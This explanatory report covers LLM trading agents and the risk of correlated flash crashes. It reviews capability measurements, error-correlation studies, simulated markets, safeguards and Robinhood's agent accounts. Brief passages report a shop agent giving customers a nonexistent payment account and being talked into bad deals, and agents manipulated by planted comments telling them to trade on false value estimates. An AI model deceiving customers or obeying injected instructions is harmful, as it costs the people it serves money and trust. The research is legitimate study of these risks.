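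METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

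### Agents at work and in business

OpenAI has measured how well its coding agents do its own researchers' work, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report, gives the figures. Without help, the agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

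These numbers put the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's research work at under four hours, far below the 16 hours that METR's tests suggest for a leading model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the charts badly overstate what agents can do. He also argues that the gap is widening, since the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His claim that the charts overstate agents' abilities is well supported, but the evidence for a widening gap is weaker, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the success rate would understate the progress.

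The figures also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. Doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, which would turn 46 per cent into 21 per cent, but the agents managed 35 per cent, perhaps because they repaired some of their errors along the way. Their failures also cluster in particular kinds of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a model's training, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing code to run finished models.

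Agents have done worse at paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Models have improved considerably since, so that score is a lower bound for late 2026.

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep its decisions consistent for weeks. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, gave discounts to staff who asked, and told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

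In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models and better tools and mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Anthropic had added another agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, so they probably shared a tendency to agree to requests.

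Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a human tester. But every model had runs that went wrong, often because the agent misread a delivery schedule, and in few of these did the agent recover. The second version simulates a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with about $8,000, up from about $5,000 for Opus 4.5 three months earlier.

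In Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation by Microsoft, customers' agents looked for things like a restaurant or a tradesperson, and businesses' agents sent them offers. Every model Microsoft tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

A person who always took the first offer would waste some money. When most buyers use agents that do this, businesses have a reason to compete on response time, and those with the slowest agents lose sales however good their offers are. The agents also all make the same mistake, so adding more buyers doesn't correct it.

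### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose each of 400 trading agents has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly selling after a headline. If their errors are independent, about 40 sell each time, give or take 6. The market can adjust to that. More than 100 would almost never sell at once. If some agents wrongly buy, their purchases offset part of the selling.

Now suppose the errors are correlated at 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average is still 40 sellers, but the standard deviation rises from 6 to 99. After most headlines, few or no agents sell, but after some, nearly all do. Testing a single agent would not reveal the difference, because each one is still wrong a tenth of the time.

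Independent errors can also break a chain of actions. If a project needs twenty agents to work in turn, one failure can stop it. In a selling cascade, an agent that misreads a falling price and does nothing adds no further selling, which lowers the feedback gain. Such errors make a takeover by automated companies less likely and do little to cause a crash.

A formula from survey statistics measures how much independent judgement a group contains. Take n agents whose errors have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The error of their average has a variance of

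σ² · (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

With m independent agents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, this equals n. When ρ is above 0, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join.

Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. It comes from Begin and colleagues, who had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. They recorded which copies were wrong on each of 50 questions, found an average correlation of 0.696 between pairs, and put that into the formula:

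10 / (1 + 9 × 0.696) = 1.38

The rounded figure of 1.4 implies a ρ of about 0.68. At that correlation, even thousands of such agents would count as about 1.5.

The figure of 1.4 is calculated from measured correlations, and it depends on the formula fairly summarising how a market combines opinions. The market's results support the figure. Ten agents betting together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2 per cent. Accuracy stayed flat as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

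The term "forecasters" is loose here, because these agents answered questions whose answers people already knew. The questions were built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies err together more than they would elsewhere. But METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a similar figure for a larger model doing different work. If the agent succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, the correlation between two attempts is about 0.67, and no number of attempts would be worth more than 1.5 independent ones.

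Training explains part of the similarity. Developers commonly adjust a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer, which also teaches it to avoid unusual ones. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model before and after this step and found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a version with almost nine times as many parameters, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75.

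### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies helps to some extent. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation fell to 0.40. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports almost the same figure for nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The first five judges accounted for 90 per cent of the panel's independence. On two of the three sets of questions, the best judge alone did better than the whole panel.

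The figure was higher for forecasts of real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The table applies the formula to these results.

| Whose errors | Correlation ρ | Worth of 10 | Worth of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in forecasting crowds | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 3.3 to 9.9 |
| Nine different models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
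| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B answering questions | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The errors of the three rival models probably correlate more than those of copies of one model because forecasting errors include bad luck, not because the rivals are really more alike. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. Bad luck also raises the correlation among human forecasters, but their figures come from different questions, so they allow only a rough comparison with the models.

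This problem also affects *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.94 between seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches, but forecasters who all know which team is stronger ought to agree. Averaging the seven models' forecasts hardly improved on those of a typical model.

Repeated runs of one model separate random error from shared error more clearly. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) compares single forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web, with the average of ten runs. Averaging reduced a common kind of inconsistency, in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite do not add up to 1, by 76 per cent. It reduced the forecasting error, measured by the Brier score, by only 6.6 per cent. Averaging removed much of the random error, but it could not remove the errors shared by all ten runs or the error due to events that nobody could have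 predicted.

Questions with a definite answer avoid that difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. This is the best evidence here that different models share real mistakes.

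### Whether better models agree more

Several studies suggest that LLM agents do fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on public tests and finds that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the tests could explain part of this. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and these questions make up a larger share of a model's errors as it gets more accurate.

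Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market situations and compared their trading decisions, which have no answer key. They first removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. What remained was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

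They estimate that averaging any number of the models would leave about half of one model's remaining variance, so the whole group would reduce variance about as much as two independent traders. They averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models, which removed some random variation and made the models look more alike than single agents would be. The link with capability rests on only 21 pairs of models, which are not independent evidence because each model appears in six of them.

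*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also reports that the strongest off-the-shelf models make tightly correlated forecasts. Forecasts from Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained were less correlated with the others. Capable models can therefore produce different forecasts, but the evidence makes it unwise to expect more variety as models improve.

Agreement does no harm when the models are right. If the price is too low and every agent notices, they all buy and the price recovers sooner. Agreement is dangerous when a situation misleads them all, and an average correlation measured over ordinary questions can understate that danger. Wang and Saxena tested three models from different companies, and all three sold the whole holding in response to a fake headline.

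Owners can make their agents less alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The ten were still equivalent to only about two independent agents. Mixing models from different developers reduced the correlation slightly further. But an investor with one agent gains nothing from choosing an unusual model for variety, and has good reason to pick whichever scores best. Of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used the same family of models.

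## Simulated markets with LLM traders

When hundreds of agents make the same mistake, its effect on a price depends on how soon their orders arrive and who trades against them. Researchers study this mainly in simulations, where they can run the same hour of trading many times, with and without the agents. Wang and Saxena's simulation is the most relevant to speed. They asked three language models how they would trade a shareholding, then filled a simulated market with agents that followed the answers.

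### What the models did with their shares

The models were Luna (gpt-5.6-luna), DeepSeek (deepseek-v4-flash) and Gemini (gemini-3.5-flash). Each one held 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. The share price had changed by between minus 6 and plus 6 per cent over the previous five minutes. The model had either just bought the shares or already lost 3 per cent on them. It saw either no news or an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. These variations made 108 market states, and each model answered three times in each.

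Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real prices. The earliest was a fake press release in 2000, which cut the company Emulex's value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. The others were a 2013 tweet from AP's hacked account, a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, and a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon.

| Share of answers that were to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
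|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No news, large price fall, holding already at a loss | 0% | up to 89% | up to 33% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with the president's name removed | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything. Luna was the most careful, and it wrote in nearly all its replies to the AP and Pentagon hoaxes that the news needed confirmation. But it usually sold on an unsourced report of an SEC investigation, so its owner could not rely on that caution.

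Gemini's response to the AP tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. With the original wording, which included his name, Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold in 96 per cent. Gemini had apparently recognised the 2013 hoax from memory, which would not help it with a new one.

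The exact news mattered less. In further tests, DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. They did so even with a longer prompt that imitated a trading team, including a risk manager who urged them to protect their capital. None of these tests let the model look for a second source, which a real agent might be able to do.

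### One headline, many sellers

The simulation covers an hour of trading in a single stock worth $100 a share, in one-second steps. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below that value. In calm conditions, selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After a burst of volatility, the same sale can lower it by up to 60 cents. Wang and Saxena included this effect because buyers withdrew in 2010. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, with the agents acting at staggered times. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with between 0 and 800 agents, and counted any fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

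The false report of an SEC investigation appears after ten minutes. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it causes a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs, rising to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300 or more. Luna and Gemini agents give similar results.

In one run with 400 agents, the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline and the price fell to about $91, before value traders brought it back within minutes. The agents' owners sold most of their shares at least 5 per cent too cheaply. On average, 400 agents cost their investors 5.2 per cent of their holdings, and 800 agents cost them 10.5 per cent. Someone who bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any agents.

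The agents crash this market because their sales arrive faster than value traders will buy near the true value. The headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents, so with 200 agents about 56,000 shares go on sale over 240 seconds, or 233 a second. Value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.90 below the true value. The rest of the fall comes from uneven timing. Several agents may happen to sell within a few seconds of one another, and because the market has become volatile by then, each sale moves the price further.

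Two variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, the market never crashes if volatility does not reduce its depth, or if each agent sells in four instalments over its 240-second cycle. With 400 agents, it crashes in both variations because the average flow alone pushes the price down by almost $6.

The shared cycle matters just as much. Wang and Saxena also gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, which spread the sales over a longer period. The headline then caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97 per cent of runs with 600. The mixed cycles are probably a better guide to a real market than the main result, because people who set up their agents separately would choose different software and settings.

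### Selling because the price has fallen

A headline triggers one round of sales, which leads to more only if some agents also sell when the price falls. Luna agents never did this, so a market full of them fell no further after a price shock than a market without agents, while DeepSeek agents deepened the fall.

Wang and Saxena tested two automatic sales in a simulated market. With 300 DeepSeek agents trading, the smaller sale caused a 2.6 per cent price fall, which turned into a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. Gemini agents sold less readily and sometimes bought after a fall, so it took 800 of them to reach a similar rate.

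The larger sale, 220,000 shares in five minutes, is about as severe as the 2010 crash. It lowers the price by 9.2 per cent without agents and by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents. If those agents decide every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price falls by 35.9 per cent.

A simple calculation comes close to these results. The estimated price fall in dollars is the combined selling rate of the automatic sale and the agents, in shares per second, divided by the 80 shares a second that value traders buy for each dollar of discount. This assumes that every agent sells within one cycle. With 400 agents on a 240-second cycle, the estimate is (733 + 500)/80, or $15.40, which is 15.4 per cent of the share's $100 value.

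| Setting | Fall by this calculation | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, every 240 seconds | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 agents, every 240 seconds | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 agents, every 120 seconds | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 agents, every 60 seconds | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 400 agents, every 240 seconds, half the value traders | 30.8% | 31.6% |
| 400 agents, every 240 seconds, twice the value traders | 7.7% | 8.6% |

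The close match suggests that the simulated crash is mainly one large extra round of selling. Each agent starts with 300 shares, and most have none left after their first sale, so the selling can't keep growing from round to round. An automatic sale of 220,000 shares can trigger about 120,000 more. When these agents decide faster, they sell about the same number of shares in less time while value traders buy at the same pace, which makes the crash deeper as well as quicker.

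How agents respond to falling prices also depends on their owners' instructions. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to the prompt that described the investor as one of five types, such as a conservative retiree or a momentum trader (who buys rising shares and sells falling ones). With all five types in the market, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger crash from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent. Luna agents usually do not react to price changes, but this is not guaranteed, because an owner can change it with one sentence in the prompt.

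### What stopped the selling, and what made it worse

Wang and Saxena then tested several safeguards. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's price bands and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
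| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt on the agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limit together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents from the three models, the exchange never paused trading. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, and by then the five-minute average that sets the price band has also begun to fall. An exchange could narrow the band, but it would then pause trading more often on ordinary days.

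The halt on the agents' orders is much more sensitive. It blocks them for ten minutes when the price drops within a minute by three times the typical one-minute movement in a calm market. Judging by the random noise in this market, that is a drop of around 20 cents, which two agents can cause if they happen to sell together. With nothing wrong in the market, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered the halt about once every hour and forty minutes. Gemini agents, which trade more, triggered it more than twice an hour. Raising the threshold to five times the typical movement reduced the false alarms, and the halt and the loss limit together still kept every fall within 1.5 points of the level without agents.

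The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. This prevents selling in response to a price fall, but not some sales triggered by headlines, because an agent can sell everything before it has lost any money. A broker could impose both safeguards, because neither requires interpreting the news or the model's reasoning.

A loss limit that sells the shares has the opposite effect. With stop orders set at a 3 per cent loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a price fall of more than half. The futures exchange's automatic halt guarded against this kind of chain reaction in 2010. If the thresholds are close together, all 120,000 shares can go on sale within seconds, which would take $48 off the price even if the market stayed as deep as on a calm day. US price bands would interrupt such a sudden fall, so the size of the collapse applies to a market without them. But ordinary investors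 do use stop orders, and many of those orders added to the selling in 2010.

Requiring agents to confirm news with a second source prevents headline crashes if the check works, but it can fail when one outlet copies another. If the check fails for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashes the market in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only where a report came from would probably not have caught the four historical hoaxes, which came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

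Wang and Saxena tested whether halting the agents would trap investors when bad news is true. They cut the share's real value by 8 per cent. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price roughly 10 per cent below the share's new value, and their investors did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and the loss limit, the price settled close to the new value.

### Agents that know what a share is worth

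LLM traders can also act as value traders. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which each agent receives an imperfect estimate of the share's true value before it trades. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker. The true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two-thirds. Ross and colleagues judge the market by how closely its price follows the true value.

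With all three models tested, prices followed value more closely as LLM agents replaced noise traders. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smallest with Gemini because it placed the largest orders for a given difference between price and value.

In a second experiment, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. With only LLM traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Sonnet did worst, with only 42 per cent of its orders moving the price towards the true value. When the comments were ordinary market chatter with no consistent message, every order from every model moved the price in the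 right direction.

Noise traders are an easy standard to beat because they trade without information about value. Three to five runs per setting is also few. The false comments were unusually strong, since they were unanimous, repeated every round and gave direct instructions. The contrast with Wang and Saxena is still informative, because their agents saw recent prices and sometimes a headline but had no estimate of value, so they could not tell whether a lower price was a bargain.

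Giving agents such an estimate should therefore reduce selling triggered only by a price fall. It will help less against a false report about the company. If the SEC really were investigating the accounts, yesterday's estimate of the share's value might be wrong, and selling could be sensible.

### When agents act together without a headline

An investor's best choice sometimes depends on what other investors do. If many people withdraw money from a fund at once, the fund has to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay bear part of the loss. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests LLMs and Q-learning programs in this situation. Q-learning programs try each action many times and come to favor the one that has earned the most. They are simple examples of the learning methods that algorithmic traders already use.

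Economic theory predicts that everyone withdraws when the fund's investments are weak and everyone stays when they are strong. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor wants to do what the others do. The Q-learning programs settled on a sharp rule in this middle range, so they all withdrew or all stayed. Given identical prompts, the LLMs made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them withdrew.

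The Q-learning programs did worse once the fund could default, although in theory this should not matter if the average return stays the same. A program that stays invested and suffers a default then stays less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that staying usually pays. According to the ECB's summary of the work, all the Q-learning investors withdrew even when the investments were strong. LLMs never did so, because they worked out the average return instead of learning from a bad experience.

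Disagreement among LLMs is only partly reassuring. Anand and colleagues found that when each LLM received its own slightly inaccurate information about the investments, the LLMs' expectations converged and they withdrew at about the same threshold. A headline might also give agents a common reason to act. The LLMs disagreed about one another's intentions, whereas the high correlations between LLMs in earlier studies mostly concerned facts, forecasts or the value of an asset.

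The game has no clock, so it can't show how soon a run on a fund would happen, but it shows that "AI traders" is too broad a category for predicting a crash. Anand and colleagues also draw on work by Dou, Goldstein and a co-author on AI speculators. In simulated asset markets, learning programs can learn to earn excess profits without communicating, as if they had agreed not to compete. They can also settle on strategies that make no sense in game theory. Both findings are reasons to watch how such programs interact, but excess profits are a different harm from a crash, and speculators that hold back from competing won't necessarily rush to sell.

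Shared views and shared rules can also have different effects. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) modelled automated wealth management, in which agents manage many clients' savings. Equations generate the agents' opinions instead of language models, with correlations based on measurements of real models. The agents trade 20 stocks in daily steps, and price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

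Most clients use one of a few providers, so their agents' opinions are similar and together amount to only about two independent opinions. This similarity had little effect on the market as a whole, because an agent that rates one share poorly usually buys another. Market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules, which make many clients' agents sell on the same day. One rule cuts a client's shareholding when prices become more volatile, and another halves it when the client has lost 15 per cent.

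Kohli measured the damage as how much agents deepened the fall in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The damage was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Doubling the agents' share of the market would increase it by about 40 per cent. Spreading clients across more AI providers made no difference. Combining varied risk rules, trading spread over several days and a limit on how much agents could trade cut the damage by 63 per cent.

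Kohli also calculates that agents holding 10 per cent of the market would have deepened the crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points. That figure depends on many assumptions about how clients behave and how prices respond, and 10 per cent is a large share of the market. The distinction between opinions and rules is more useful, and it fits Wang and Saxena's results. Different models still caused a crash when they sold on the same headline, but giving agents different decision cycles made a crash much less likely. A regulator who wanted to prevent sudden selling would learn more from the agents' standing instructions than from knowing which company's model each one uses.

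### Which results would hold in a deep market

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how much money is waiting to buy. In Wang and Saxena's market, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent, a drop they compare to that of a thinly traded share. They also tried markets 2, 5 and 10 times deeper. A crash became nearly certain with about 300 agents for each multiple of the original depth, or about 3,000 in the deepest market. The result for 200 agents did not scale up in the same way. With 200 agents for each multiple, the deeper markets crashed in at most 24 per cent of runs, because a larger population's sales arrive more evenly.

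If that pattern continues, a market 100 times deeper than the original would need 30,000 agents, each holding about $30,000 of the same share and selling all of it within a few minutes. Those 30,000 agents would be a fifth of the roughly 150,000 agent-run accounts that Robinhood, a US retail broker, reported in September 2026. The mutual fund company's $4.1 billion sale of index futures in 2010 equals the combined holdings of about 137,000 such agents. It is therefore much easier to imagine agents crashing one small company's share this way than the whole market.

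Once a crash has started, agents should also make the price fall further in a deep market, in proportion to their holdings. In the original market, it takes about 64 agents to lower the price by each additional percentage point, so a market 100 times as deep would require about 6,400. The change from a small dip to a flash crash is less likely to persist in a deep market. With twice as many value traders, the smaller automatic sale lowered the price by only 2.2 per cent, even with 400 DeepSeek agents.

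Value traders in Wang and Saxena's simulation always know that the share is worth $100, never run short of money and never wait to check the news. Real buyers did wait in 2010. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) models that behaviour with market makers who cancel their offers once volatility passes a limit. An LLM chose plausible settings for the simulated traders beforehand but did no trading. With those settings, 17.6 per cent of 500 runs crashed, compared with 0.8 per cent when the settings came from broad random ranges. The comparison tests the settings and not LLM traders, but it is a reminder that a market's apparent depth can vanish when it matters. On the other hand, a sudden 5 per cent fall in a real share's price would attract buyers who had not been watching it, and Wang and Saxena's simulation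 has no such buyers.

The simulated agents do not learn, and they cannot read a denial or change their decisions after placing an order. This is a fair simplification over a single hour, since each decision takes four minutes and leaves little time to learn. But over several months, owners who lost money on a hoax would change their agents' settings or switch them off, so the simulation is a better guide to the first such crash than to later ones.

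The results are also uncertain because the agents' behaviour in each market situation is based on only nine model answers. To measure this uncertainty, Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew the nine answers at random. The larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent in nine out of ten redraws. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the smaller sale became a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so that result is almost useless as a prediction. The main results are more reliable because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time.

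Wang and Saxena also replaced the stored answers with live calls to Luna for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, the same as with the stored answers. But Luna was the easiest of the three models to check, because its answers don't depend on price changes. Live calls to DeepSeek would have been a harder test, because they would have shown how it reacts to a fall caused by its own copies.

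The safeguards' effect depends least on these details. Across 15 versions of the market, with different depths, decision delays and mixtures of agents, the halt and the loss limit together kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. In both deep and thin markets, they work by keeping most of the agents' shares from going on sale. In a real market, every broker whose customers use such agents would have to impose these safeguards.

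## LLM agents that already trade, buy and pay

Wang and Saxena gave each agent in their simulation $30,000 worth of a single stock. Real agents at Robinhood, the US retail broker, have far less to trade with.

In May 2026, Robinhood let customers with technical skills connect their own agents, such as Claude Code or Codex. At the end of September it built agents into its app and opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user named an agent, chose one of three models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed instructions in plain English. Users can give a simple instruction, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares, or set up a "Loop". A Loop can have the agent check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities all night.

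Some of these agents barely differ from older trading programs. A Loop that sells when a price drops below $50 follows a fixed rule, and the LLM mainly makes that rule easier to write. But an agent told to look for opportunities has to judge the news itself, so it can make the mistakes that the simulated agents made.

### Many accounts, little money

More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by late September. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent actions a day, which TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) calls "tool queries" and finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes as uses of Robinhood's tools. A tool query can be a request for a price or an account balance, so it need not be a trade, although Roberts describes the agents as "transacting".

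The amount of money in the accounts supports this second reading. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's 27 October earnings call that customers hold more than $250 million in agentic accounts (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, a transcript in Chinese). That is about $1,700 per account, or less if many customers opened one in October. Thirty million queries a day is 200 per account. An agent could easily check prices 200 times a day, but it would be strange for the average $1,700 account to make 200 trades.

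The $250 million figure comes from a translated transcript that garbles a few other figures, so it is less certain than a number in a company filing. But it would have to be many times larger for agents to manage a substantial share of the assets on Robinhood. Robinhood (2026) reported $383 billion of customer assets at the end of October, so agents manage about one dollar in every 1,500. If they sold everything they held once a day and bought something else, they would account for about 3 per cent of Robinhood's share trading, which averaged $14.8 billion a day.

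The table compares the agents' money with the sums that mattered in earlier crashes and simulations.

| Sum | Size | As a multiple of the agents' $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings of enough agents to make a crash nearly certain in Wang and Saxena's thinly traded share | $9 million | 0.04 |
| The same for a share 100 times as deep | $900 million | 3.6 |
| The mutual fund company's sale of index futures in 2010 | $4.1 billion | 16 |
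| All customer assets at Robinhood | $383 billion | 1,500 |

Counting accounts therefore exaggerates what the agents could do. Thirty thousand simulated agents would own $900 million of shares, but 30,000 average Robinhood agent accounts hold about $50 million. Robinhood's agents do not have enough money to crash a heavily traded share in the way the simulation describes, let alone the whole market. They could crash a small company's share if about 5,400 average accounts put all their money into it and then sold within a few minutes. Small investors sometimes crowd into one company, so this could happen, but it would take nearly 4 per cent of all the money in the agents' accounts. Borrowing would reduce the number of accounts needed.

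The total could also grow quickly. If one Robinhood customer in ten opened an agentic account with the same average balance, agents would control about $4.8 billion, more than the fund company sold in 2010. At the average pace since May, however, around $50 million a month, the total would take more than six years to reach the size of that sale. Tenev says adoption is speeding up, but he was promoting a new product, and the accounts are too new to show a reliable trend.

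Besides Robinhood, Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as firms that let customers connect their own agents. Professional firms manage much more money but seem more cautious with it. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026). She warned that this could change quickly.

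### Why the agents may act together

A crash also requires the agents to sell at the same time, and Robinhood's service makes that more likely. The cheapest of its three models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of 2026, while customers pay for the other two by the token. Someone with $1,700 has a good reason to choose the free one. An earlier Luna model usually sold its whole holding when Wang and Saxena showed it an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. The new version may be less likely to do this, but if it isn't, its popularity will lead to the same mistake in many accounts.

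The agents may use the same information as well as the same model. Robinhood sells them research from 11 outside companies for $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. A $5 subscription costs $60 a year, about 3.6 per cent of the average account, and a $30 one costs more than a fifth. Most small investors will probably buy none or choose the same few cheap services. An error in a popular service could reach thousands of agents within minutes.

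Loops can also make agents act at the same time. In the simulation, giving agents different decision cycles made a crash much less likely because it spread out their sales. An instruction to check the market every morning does the opposite, since many owners will want the check around the opening. On 24 August 2015, that was a bad time to sell because few buyers were waiting. A broker could easily reduce this risk by starting each customer's Loop at a slightly different time.

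Subject to regulators' approval, Robinhood plans to offer share trading at weekends, when fewer professional buyers are likely to be at work. It has also announced perpetual futures, which are cryptocurrency contracts with no expiry date, with borrowing of up to ten times the customer's stake. Tenev intends to let agents trade more kinds of assets. If these include perpetual futures, a mistaken purchase by many agents could lead to forced sales like those in the crypto crash of October 2025, and those sales would go ahead even if every agent had stopped trading.

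### Ten million orders in nine hours

People have been slower to let agents spend money in shops. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, and a person completed the purchase. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that last step.

In February 2026, the Chinese internet company Alibaba ran a campaign with a budget of 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) to persuade people to shop through Qwen, its AI app, by typing or speaking a request. Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that from Friday 6 February, anyone who updated the app or invited a new user received a voucher for 25 yuan (about $3.60), enough for a milk tea at any of more than 300,000 shops.

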